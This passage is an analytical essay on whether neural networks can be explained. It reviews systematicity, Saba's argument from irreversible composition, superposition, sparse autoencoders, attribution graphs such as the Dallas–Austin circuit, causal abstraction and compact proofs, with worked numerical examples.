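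### Justification across many decisions

Anyone who justifies a decision is usually committed to deciding similar cases the same way. If a bank says it refused one applicant because of a past default, then approves another with the same default, the same income and no guarantor, its first explanation looks like an excuse.

Queloz builds on this kind of expectation to argue that the demand for explainable AI is part of a demand for systematic AI. Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity concerns how single thoughts are put together, but Queloz revives a broader, eighteenth-century ideal that a whole body of thought should be consistent, coherent, comprehensive, based on principles, and economical in how many principles it uses.

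The argument depends on five functions that Queloz says systematic thinking serves for people. Having beliefs at all requires some effort to avoid contradiction. People understand a claim by seeing what follows from it and what supports it. They decide whether to accept it partly by checking it against what they already accept. Connecting claims exposes hidden conflicts and biases, which is one reason judges have to show how a ruling follows from general principles. And an orderly body of knowledge is easier to teach and remember.

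Queloz argues that all five apply to AI, and calls the task of building networks that meet this standard the "hard systematicity challenge". Language models can already write explanations for their outputs, but a model may give one principle today and a conflicting one tomorrow, each of which sounds fine on its own. Queloz cites poor results on tests of long-term memory and consistency, but notes that models had become much more systematic since GPT-3 in 2020. The cited results date from 2025 or earlier, so they may overstate the problem in current models.

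Not every system has to meet the full standard. How systematic a model needs to be depends on the model, which of the five functions it has to serve, and for whom. A network that plays Go can do without a consistent set of principles, but one that helps decide on loans has to treat like cases alike.

This accounts for justification better than any method limited to one output at a time, because it explains why a bank cannot justify a refusal by describing that refusal alone. But consistent principles can still be bad. A bank that refuses everyone from one postcode is consistent and needs only one principle. Queloz accepts that systematic integration does not guarantee truth, and a bank would still need evidence about who repays and an argument that its policy is fair. The network could help supply both, but neither has to be stored in its weights.

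### Understanding the world through a network

The bank might also want to know why people like the refused applicant so often fail to repay. That question is about people and money, and the network is only a tool for answering it. Scientists who use networks to make predictions are in the same position.

Beisbart starts from networks that forecast the weather. Jonathan Weyn and colleagues trained a set of them in 2021 with almost no scientific knowledge about weather, and the forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading European centre. Suppose that a scientist runs such a network and it correctly predicts a thunderstorm. To understand why the storm happened, on Beisbart's account, the scientist must:

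- have an explanation, which is an argument that leads to the storm and contains a law of nature, a cause, a mechanism or a pattern that unifies many cases
- have one that is correct, at least in its main respects
- accept it
- have good grounds for accepting it
- be able to reason with it, for example about what would have happened if the air had been drier

The network provides only one argument for its forecast, and it has two premises. The first gives the measured temperatures, pressures and so on, and the second is that later values depend on earlier ones as the network's function f describes. The forecast follows, but the second premise is not a recognisable law or mechanism. It might break down into assumptions that are, but the scientist does not know whether it does, and so has no explanation to accept or reason with. A conventional weather simulation is different because its programmers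 put known laws of fluid motion into it, even if its user finds it just as hard to follow.

Researchers have sometimes found a law in a network. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of bodies in the solar system and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". The researchers had built the network around forces between pairs of bodies and had assumed two of Newton's laws of motion, so they already had most of the explanation. The phrase describes this case fairly, though the network did learn the part they had left out.

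Other philosophers are more optimistic. Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that opacity hinders understanding less than a lack of good evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. In 2020, Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger described a machine-learning model, not a neural network, that reproduced the observed global warming only when its inputs included human influence on the climate. This suggests that human influence is at least part of the cause.

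Beisbart agrees that such experiments can contribute to understanding, but points out that they require several runs of the model and some prior knowledge. The inference fails if changing one input also changes another cause that the model leaves out. For example, a loan network might predict more defaults when only the postcode changes, but the postcode could be correlated with insecure jobs, which the bank never recorded. Finding a partial cause also falls far short of a full explanation.

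The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Sullivan and the others describe what researchers can learn by experimenting with a network, while Beisbart's negative conclusion applies to someone who has only trained a network and read off a prediction. That conclusion is also about what people know, since Beisbart allows that a network may contain an explanation. It would change if researchers could describe the network's workings in terms of air masses and heat instead of neurons.

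Beisbart does not object in principle to a less direct route. If a network predicted correctly across an extremely broad range of cases, we could reasonably infer that it tracks the relevant laws or causes, even if nobody could say what they were. Beisbart thought the networks of 2025 had too narrow a range for this inference. That judgement was about networks trained for one specific task and does not automatically apply to general-purpose models.

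## The argument that irreversible composition rules out explanation

Walid Saba's case for the strongest form of claim B, in a post for Communications of the ACM, is a short proof:

1. There can be no explanation without semantics.
2. There can be no semantics without invertible compositionality, which means being able to get back from a whole to the parts that produced it.
3. Composition in deep networks is irreversible.
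4. Therefore nobody can explain deep networks.

Saba cites Browne and Swift's *Semantics and explanation* (2020) for the first premise and Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) for the other two.

The proof is based on the idea that explanation is "inference in reverse", meaning that a person justifies a decision by retracing the steps that led to it. Saba says that symbolic systems allow this because they keep a record of how their parts fit together, whereas a network adds its parts into a sum and can no longer recover them. The conclusion follows from the premises if "invertible" means the same thing throughout, so whether the proof succeeds then depends on whether the premises are true.

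### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

The case for the first premise starts from a puzzle about counterfactual explanations like the one for the refused loan applicant. A counterfactual explanation is found by searching for the closest input that would have led to a different output. Browne and Swift point out that researchers have been solving the same problem since 2014 to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network confidently give a wrong answer.

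Such small changes can add up. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Raising every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering the rest by 0.01 increases the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. That could easily change the label, though no pixel looks different. A list of the 10,000 changes is a correct counterfactual, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the classifier's decision.

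Wachter and colleagues acknowledged the equivalence in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), but gave two reasons why their counterfactuals explain a decision and adversarial examples do not. They argued first that adversarial research used unsuitable measures of distance, which favour small changes to many inputs over larger changes to a few. Browne and Swift reply that changing a single pixel is often enough to fool an image classifier, and that the result is no more informative. Wachter and colleagues' second reason was that the altered images do not come from the space of real images. Browne and Swift reply that people manipulate images all the time, and that some adversarial images still fool networks after being printed and photographed with a poor camera.

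Browne and Swift conclude that a counterfactual explains a decision only if it changes quantities that mean something to the person who hears it, such as income rather than the redness of one pixel. A counterfactual that names race as the deciding factor in a hiring decision also explains the decision, even though it is a reason to throw the decision out. But deep networks often work on raw pixels, letters or sound samples, so researchers must either find meanings in the hidden layers or "concede defeat".

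They also imagine a successful explanation. If hidden neuron 41435 responded to hubcaps, one could explain that the network labelled a picture "building" because this neuron's activation was only 0.32, and that at 0.87 the label would have been "car". Saba thinks this can never work and gives up on such explanations.

The first premise is plausible for explanations meant for people, but Browne and Swift use "semantics" in a weaker sense than Saba's proof requires. For them, whether a hidden unit means "whiskers" depends on how reliably its activity correlates with whiskers. In this sense a smoke alarm's beep means smoke, although nobody can tell from the beep what is burning. They also hold that existing methods can explain networks whose inputs are meaningful. Such networks would include a bank's deep network that takes income and credit history as inputs, so Saba's conclusion about all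 deep networks conflicts with the paper he relies on.

### Meaning without inversion

Fodor and Pylyshyn's principle of compositionality concerns how parts contribute to wholes. It requires a word to make approximately the same contribution to the meaning of every expression in which it occurs. They do not argue that semantics requires invertible compositionality, and neither "invertible" nor "irreversible" appears in their paper.

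They also accept that a network's nodes can have meanings. In one of their examples, activity in a node labelled "A&B" causes activity in a node labelled "A". Both nodes represent something, and the objection is that the first does not contain the second as a part. They therefore deny that such networks have constituent structure, whereas Saba cites them to show that networks have no semantics at all.

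Gottlob Frege's logic is a counterexample to Saba's second premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) calls Frege's account of this logic a milestone of compositional semantics. In it, names refer to objects, and a predicate such as "conquered" refers to a function from objects to truth values. "Caesar conquered Gaul" therefore refers to this function's value for Caesar and Gaul, which is "true". Every other true sentence refers to the same value, so nobody can recover Caesar from it. Frege added a finer level of meaning, called sense, on which true sentences differ, but reference in this part of the logic is compositional without it, and irreversible.

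Saba's premise is closer to reverse compositionality, the principle that two expressions with the same meaning must also have the same structure, and parts with the same meanings. By this principle, "book thief" and "biblioklept", a rare word for a book thief, cannot be synonyms. Fodor defended reverse compositionality in 1998, and again with Ernest Lepore in 2001, but other philosophers reject it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it neither follows from ordinary compositionality nor implies it, and some of its supporters apply it only to thought. The premise therefore needs its own argument, which the 1988 paper does not provide.

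### The neuron with an output of 0.87

Saba's own evidence for irreversibility is a version of the hubcap neuron with only two inputs, which computes ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). The inputs and weights cannot be recovered from an output of 0.87. Inputs (1, 2) with weights (0.27, 0.3) give 0.27 + 0.6 = 0.87, and inputs (3, 1) with weights (0.2, 0.27) give 0.6 + 0.27 = 0.87. Infinitely many other combinations give the same output, because one can choose both inputs and the first weight almost freely and then solve for the second weight. Saba concludes that no neuron or collection of neurons can have a recoverable meaning.

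The arithmetic is right, but someone explaining a decision has much more than the number 0.87. A trained network's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who runs the network can record every activation. If the record shows inputs (1, 2) and weights (0.27, 0.3), the other combinations that give 0.87 are irrelevant because they didn't occur. If nobody kept a record, running the network again on the same picture will normally produce one.

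Ordinary addition is irreversible in the same way, since 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 both give 5. In a later post, *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, Saba's model of an explicable computation is the evaluation of 3 × (5 + 2). The answer, 21, could also have come from 20 + 1, and nothing about the number 21 rules this out. The calculation is explicable because one can write down its derivation:

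3 × (5 + 2) = 3 × 7 = 21

The neuron has a derivation too:

ReLU(0.27 × 1 + 0.3 × 2) = ReLU(0.87) = 0.87

Saba treats irreversible results as if their derivations were lost. A result is irreversible when more than one starting point leads to it, but its derivation is lost only when no record of the steps survives and nobody can repeat them. Calculators and neural networks both produce irreversible results all the time, and their steps can still be recorded or repeated.

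The Communications of the ACM post also calls the decomposition of a vector "undecidable" because there are infinitely many ways to do it. In computer science, a yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every case correctly. The standard example is determining whether a given program will ever stop. Checking whether particular inputs and weights give 0.87 takes two multiplications and an addition, so that problem is decidable. Saba is describing underdetermination, where the available information fits more than one answer.

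More information can cure underdetermination. The weights alone are not enough for a single neuron, since with weights (0.27, 0.3) the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1.1) both give 0.87. But suppose a second neuron receives the same inputs, has both weights equal to 1, and outputs 3. Then

0.27x₁ + 0.3x₂ = 0.87
x₁ + x₂ = 3

and the only solution is (1, 2). Two neurons together can preserve information that each of them loses.

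### Inverting a whole language model

Similarly, several components of a transformer language model are many-to-one. Normalisation, for example, subtracts the average from a list of numbers, which turns both (1, 3) and (2, 4) into (−1, 1). Yet Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the map from a text to the model's final internal state is almost surely injective, meaning that no two texts lead to the same state.

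The proof takes two different texts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of falling in. Constructing weights that give the two texts different final states rules out the first case. Random starting weights therefore almost surely give the texts different final states too, and the proof shows that this remains true after any finite number of ordinary training steps.

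Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm for recovering the text from the weights and the internal state at each position. The first state depends only on the first token (a word or piece of a word), so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It keeps that token and repeats the search at the next position. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) ran the algorithm on 100 ten-token texts with GPT-2 and recovered all of them exactly, at 0.65 seconds per token. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from internal states to a model's output probabilities.

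The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and deliberately coarse rounding can make two texts collide. In practice, billions of comparisons on six language models found no collisions. A network can be reversible as a whole even if many of its steps are not, so Saba's third premise is false as a general claim about deep networks.

This does not make language models explainable. The theorem also covers an untrained network with random weights, where nobody would look for meaningful parts. Invertibility is therefore not sufficient for meaning, and Frege's logic shows that it is not necessary either.

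### A complete record of unlabelled parts

The argument is better without the appeal to invertibility. Saba writes that a hidden unit does not by itself refer to anything people can understand, and the later post calls the small features inside networks "semantically meaningless". In this version, the record of a network's computation is complete, but its parts have no settled meaning.

The two derivations above differ in this way. In 3 × (5 + 2), the numeral 5 stands for the same number as everywhere else, so a reader who knows the rules can follow each step and apply them to new expressions. A reader can check the arithmetic in 0.27 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 without knowing what the inputs 1 and 2 measure. If the first input reliably measured roundness and the second metallic shine, the calculation would start to explain why the neuron responds to hubcaps.

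This is claim A's premise about meaningful parts, applied to explanation, and it resembles Nefdt's puzzle. Fodor and Pylyshyn give it little support, since they describe the small features in connectionist theories as ordinary semantic features that need not correspond to English words. Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn's criticism of networks two years later in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointing to numerous attempts to build structured representations in networks, although Saba says the criticism has never been answered.

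Saba concedes that a collection of hidden units usually represents some recognisable feature, such as a cat's whiskers. Such collections would be meaningful parts. He dismisses them only because the network then combines them irreversibly, but irreversibility turned out not to matter.

*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues more cautiously that the available evidence does not justify a general belief that a model's units, layers or weights represent individual aspects of its subject. Scientists can at most say that the model represents its subject as a whole. This is a claim about evidence, so later findings could overturn it.

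AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* objects to explaining complex systems from their smallest parts, noting that meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule. Meteorologists do, however, explain storms in terms of fronts and pressure. The comparison is a good reason not to analyze a network weight by weight, but it leaves open whether the network has larger parts with stable meanings.

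The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the debate about connectionism tends to turn on whether thoughts have meaningful constituents, and whether these contribute the same thing to every thought in which they occur. Both questions suggest tests for a network. If neuron 41435 really means "hubcap":

- Its activity should track hubcaps in pictures that played no part in choosing the label, including pictures of similar objects such as dinner plates.
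- Raising its activation from 0.32 to 0.87 should change "building" to "car", and in other pictures the same change should have effects that make sense for hubcaps.

New pictures are important because the search covers so many candidates. Browne and Swift note that combinations of neurons may be as meaningful as single neurons, which makes the number of candidates practically infinite, and some will match a concept by chance. Explaining the whole network would also require labelled parts that account for most of its decisions.

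If a network passes these tests, the surviving argument is false for that network, as researchers have already shown for the small network that learned "jump twice". A failure would be harder to interpret, because the parts might exist but be difficult to find. It would be more convincing if the same search method had reliably found parts that researchers had deliberately planted in other networks.

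## Breaking a trained network into parts

Claim A depends on its fourth premise, that no way of dividing up a trained network yields parts with settled meanings. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, have spent years looking for such parts and have found many candidates, but it is harder to say whether these are the network's own parts or reflect just one of many ways to describe it.

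### Neurons, layers and superposition

Single neurons are the obvious candidates, but early results were discouraging because many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. According to the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, only 5,203 of these explanations, fewer than 2%, captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity.

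The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction instead of a neuron of its own. Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to keep track of three features. It can use three directions that are 120 degrees apart:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the earlier layer's state by the feature's direction entry by entry, adds the products, and applies ReLU. If only A is present, the state is (1, 0). The reading for A is 1, and the readings for B and C are −0.5, which ReLU changes to 0. If A and B are both present, the state is (0.5, 0.87), and the right features are detected at half strength, with a reading of 0.5 each. If all three are present, their directions cancel, so the state is (0, 0) and every reading is 0.

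So the scheme works if the features rarely occur together. It also makes individual neurons hard to interpret, since the first neuron's activation rises for A and falls for B and C. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles and barely interfere.

Layers are also poor candidates for parts, because several layers can each do part of one step, and one layer can contribute to many steps at once. This is possible because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which every later layer can read.

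The case against using neurons as the parts has weakened recently. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to develop the superposition hypothesis and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its evidence. The newsletter post *I Can See Everything* (2026) quotes his argument. One famous neuron in an image network responded to both cats and cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share. Another neuron, in a language model, first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". On this view, neurons group things that are similar for the network's purposes, and people missed the similarity. A neuron that can be positive or negative has two "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles had one main function and another 7% or so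 had two related functions.

The 2% and 90% figures are not comparable. The 2% figure measured how well a short text predicted a neuron's activity in a small 2019 model, while the 90% figure is a judgement about whether a single concept covers most of what a neuron does. A broad enough concept will cover almost anything, so the audits need to show that the explanations also predict activity on new text.

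A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) offered some independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They report that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. They selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, without extra training. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

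### Finding features and connecting them

For several years, most of the field looked for directions instead. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, proposed a tool for finding them that became standard. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that takes a state x from inside the model and computes

f = ReLU(Ex + b)
x̂ = Df + c

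where E and D are tables of weights and b and c are lists of constants. The list f has one entry for each candidate feature and is usually much longer than x. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ · (the sum of the entries of f)

so the copy x̂ has to be close to x, while the second term keeps most entries of f at zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse copy. The whole collection of features is called a dictionary.

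In the example with two neurons, E and D could both contain the directions of A, B and C. The state (1, 0) then gives f = (1, 0, 0) and a perfect copy. The state (0.5, 0.87) gives f = (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the copy is half as long as the original. Researchers call the missing part the error. To name each feature, they look at the texts that activate it most, or have another language model do this.

A sparse autoencoder describes a state but not how the network gets from one state to the next. For that, researchers use a transcoder, which has the same form but learns to predict a layer's output from its input. Each of its features has a reading direction e, which determines when the feature is active, and a writing direction d, which it adds to the output. If a feature s has activation a, its contribution to a later feature t is

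a · (d of s) · (e of t)

where the second dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. For example, if s is active at 3 and the two directions have a product of 0.4, s contributes 1.2 to t. This simple rule holds only if one keeps attention and normalisation fixed at the values they had for a particular prompt. Drawing all the large contributions for that prompt gives an attribution graph, and a group of connected features with an identifiable job is a circuit.

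### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones, so a single feature can represent a step that several layers share.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". After the researchers had grouped similar features, the main part of the graph was:

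1. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas".
2. Features for "capital" and "state" activate features that push the model to name some capital.
3. The "Texas" features and the "name a capital" features together activate features that push the model to say "Austin".

The graph also contained a shortcut from "Dallas" straight to "Austin", so the two-step route was not the only one.

A graph like this is a hypothesis, because it describes the transcoder, which only approximates the model. To test it, the researchers ran the model on a similar prompt about Oakland and recorded which features stood for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and switched on the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento". Using Georgia's features instead gave "Atlanta". The method also worked for some places that are not US states, such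 as British Columbia, but they had to switch those features on more strongly.

This is good evidence that the model has a replaceable part that represents the state, because the rest of the circuit processes the new state just as it processed Texas. In one respect this is better evidence than the "jump twice" experiment, since nobody designed a grammar for Claude to learn.

But the same researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also describes only one prompt. Because attention is held fixed, the graph does not explain why the model attended to the words it did, and the errors appear as nodes with no explanation. The Dallas circuit is therefore a counterexample to the claim that large networks never have meaningful parts, but it is far from a list of generators for the whole model.

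### Features that depend on the dictionary

If features are the network's own parts, different searches should find the same ones, but results from 2023 already suggested that they might not. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of several sizes on one small model. A small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger one had three, which responded mainly to the digits, the letters, and strings that encode ordinary text, respectively.

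In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries not only split the features of smaller ones into finer detail but also contained features with information that the smaller ones had missed. They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary, and it broke these down further. For example, a feature for Einstein became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that the method does not arrive at a complete set of basic parts at any dictionary size.

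The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its random starting weights. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only those weights. With about 131,000 features in each autoencoder, only 30% of the features were shared.

The names people give to features may also be inaccurate. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a review of these techniques, mentions a feature that seemed to mean "God" but could also respond to vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also score well on the standard metrics, so a high score does not show that a feature comes from anything the network learned.

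The Dallas result still holds despite this instability, because the researchers tested those features by changing them. An unstable dictionary can still contain many directions that the model uses. But the instability does mean that "the features of this network" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the dictionary. One proposal is to choose the dictionary that allows the shortest description of the network.

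### Thousands of explanations for XOR

Nobody can check every possible explanation of a large model, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough that they could list nearly every explanation. Their main example was a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, which had learned to compute XOR perfectly.

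They began by looking for circuits. They deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and kept each remaining piece that still computed XOR by itself. They found 85.

The next step was to look for ways to read each piece as a set of logic gates. For the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), a neuron that computes x + y has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. It is an OR gate if values above 0.5 count as "true", and an AND gate if only values above 1.5 do. A reading is acceptable if it is consistent, meaning that each gate's value follows from the values of the gates before it, just as each neuron's activation follows from the activations before it. Suppose the only other hidden neuron computes ReLU(x + y − 1), which is AND. Then x + y has to be read as OR. If both neurons were AND, the output gate would receive the same values for (0, 0) and (0, 1), even though its own value must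 be different for these two inputs.

The consistency rule settles this case, but it usually leaves many readings. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction. They wrote down two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps, even under intervention. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and they could be placed in the network in 159 ways.

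As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm method. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. A bigger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

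These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. Two explanations count as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons, as one would expect in a network with spare capacity. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as gates were added, up to four, and didn't clearly change beyond that. A language model has to compute far more with its neurons, but nobody has shown that this is enough to make the explanation unique.

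It is also unclear how much uniqueness matters. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who wants only to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. But someone who asks how a particular network computes XOR, and gets two different algorithms that both pass every test, still doesn't know how the network does it.

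### Matching a network to an algorithm

The test that Méloux and colleagues used in the second search comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when an algorithm is a correct simplified account of a network. The basic operation is an interchange intervention, in which researchers run the network on a "source" input, record an internal value, and paste it into a run on a "base" input. They then make the corresponding swap in the algorithm. If the network and the algorithm always give the same answer, the recorded value plays the same role in the network as the matching variable does in the algorithm.

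The two loan networks, which make identical decisions, show what this adds to testing behaviour. An algorithm could first compute m, which is true if the applicant has a high income and no default, and then approve the loan if m is true or there is a guarantor. The first network's hidden neuron, ReLU(i + c − 1), should correspond to m.

Suppose the base applicant has nothing in their favour, and the source applicant has a high income, a clean record and no guarantor. The neuron's value for the source is 1. Pasting that value into the base run gives a score of 1 + 0 = 1, so the network approves the loan. The algorithm also approves it, because m is now true. Eight kinds of applicant make 64 pairs of base and source, and the network's output matches the algorithm's on all of them.

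The second network computes ReLU(i + c + 2g − 1) in a single neuron. If the base is an applicant whose only advantage is a guarantor and the source is an applicant with no advantages, the algorithm still approves after the swap, because the base applicant has a guarantor. But the network refuses, because its neuron also encodes the guarantor and the swap sets the neuron's value to 0. The network and the algorithm agree on only 40 of the 64 pairs. The swap test thus detects a difference between the two networks' mechanisms that no test of their decisions could.

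In this example, the variable m corresponds to one neuron. *Constructive* causal abstraction generalises this by assigning each variable of the algorithm its own block of neurons, with no overlap. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions alone is not enough to locate a variable in the network. In real networks, a variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first transform the network's state with an alignment map and then swap part of the result. The map must be reversible so that they can turn the edited result back into a network state. Distributed alignment search trains the map to make the network and the algorithm agree as often as possible.

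The amount of freedom the map has turns out to be crucial. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- there are at most countably many inputs, as there are for text
- different inputs always lead to different states in every layer
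- in every layer, each possible output has some state that produces it
- the network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order
- the network solves the task

The second assumption is roughly what Nikolaou and colleagues proved about language models, so it is not far-fetched.

The result is possible because every input leaves a unique state. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore identify the input, compute the value of the algorithm's variable, and store it where the swap will happen. After the swap, the map can compute the algorithm's answer and output a state that makes the network produce it. The map performs all of the computation except the network's last step.

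Sutter and colleagues also showed that training can find such maps. In one task, Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks one. A flexible map achieved 100% agreement even on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. On another task, comparing pairs of vectors, agreement exceeded 80% for a small network with random weights.

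The usual reply is to restrict the map, and the same experiments give this some support. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only rotations of the state and similar linear maps, agreement was nearly perfect only for the fully trained model, and during training it roughly followed the model's ability at the task. A flexible map achieved nearly perfect agreement at every stage, including thousands of steps before the model could do the task. But the flexible maps failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the maps' training data. A map that works only for familiar names is a lookup table, so testing on new material excludes many bad maps.

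However, linear maps are justified only if networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some of it in other ways. Sutter and colleagues admit that they have no formal argument for preferring the linear results. Linear maps also sometimes agreed with the algorithm more often than the network got the task right, which suggests that these maps, too, were performing part of the computation.

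In November 2026, part of the same group found another way that linear maps can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a thought experiment about a model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. An added neuron records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. A linear map can still make it look as if gender controlled the verb.

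For example, suppose the state is (number, gender), and the model outputs "are" if the first entry is positive and "is" if it is negative. The state for "the man" is (−0.5, −1), and the state for "the woman" is (−0.5, 1). The map picks out the diagonal direction, halfway between the number and gender axes. Along this direction, the states differ by (1, 1), so swapping the woman's value into the man's sentence gives (−0.5, −1) + (1, 1) = (0.5, 0), and the model outputs "are". The original states differ only in the gender neuron, but the swap along the diagonal also changes the number entry, which controls the verb.

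In this case the unedited sentences would expose the mistake, because the model outputs "is" after both "the man" and "the woman". But *Parasite Features* also found such false features in real models, on verb agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Agreement under intervention is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a correct account of a mechanism. Restricted tests are still useful because they reject many wrong accounts, as the second loan network shows.

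### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Another way to judge an explanation is to use it in a proof. If researchers understand how a network works, they should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. The better their understanding, the shorter the proof can be for a given guarantee. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues introduced this approach, called compact proofs, in 2024.

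They trained 151 very small transformers to find the largest of a few numbers. In the main version, each input is four numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Trying all of them gives the exact accuracy, about 99.9% on average, and doesn't require understanding how the network works.

The mechanism is simple. The model has one attention head, which pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. Here is an idealised version of the proof, with invented figures:

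1. Each smaller number gets at most a tenth as much attention as the largest. The largest therefore gets at least 1/(1 + 3 × 0.1) = 77% of the attention, and the other three share at most 23%.
2. Full attention to the largest number would put the right answer at least 10 points ahead of any other.
3. Full attention to a smaller number would put a wrong answer at most 12 points ahead of the right one.
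4. The right answer therefore wins by at least 0.77 × 10 − 0.23 × 12 = 4.9 points, whatever the four numbers are.

Checking these steps requires looking at no more than three numbers at a time: the largest, a smaller one, and the last in the list, which also affects the head's attention. There are only 64³ = 262,144 such triples. This reduction comes entirely from knowing that the head attends and copies.

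The real proofs are harder, since a number just below the largest gets almost as much attention. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and measured the length of each proof and the accuracy it guaranteed. Proofs based on triples still guaranteed an accuracy above 90% on average. Shorter proofs also replaced some of the model's tables of weights with simple approximations, and of these, some guaranteed roughly 80% and others much less. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful account of the mechanism guaranteed higher accuracy.

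The guarantees fell mainly because of what the approximations leave out. A table of weights might be a simple pattern plus many small errors with no pattern. Suppose 64 such errors, each of size 0.1, affect the score. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.1 × √64 = 0.8, well below a margin of 4.9. But a short proof cannot include a check of every error, so it has to allow for the worst case, in which they all have the same sign and add up to 6.4. That exceeds the margin, so the guarantee is lost even though the network works correctly. When several tables are multiplied together, these allowances multiply as well.

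Later work has extended the method without removing this obstacle. In a paper presented in 2025, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues applied it to networks that learned to combine the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Their explanation gave a proof that ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Earlier explanations of the same kind of network had looked convincing but gave no useful guarantee. For small networks that add numbers as on a clock face, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues shortened the treatment of ReLU layers, which had required the most computation.

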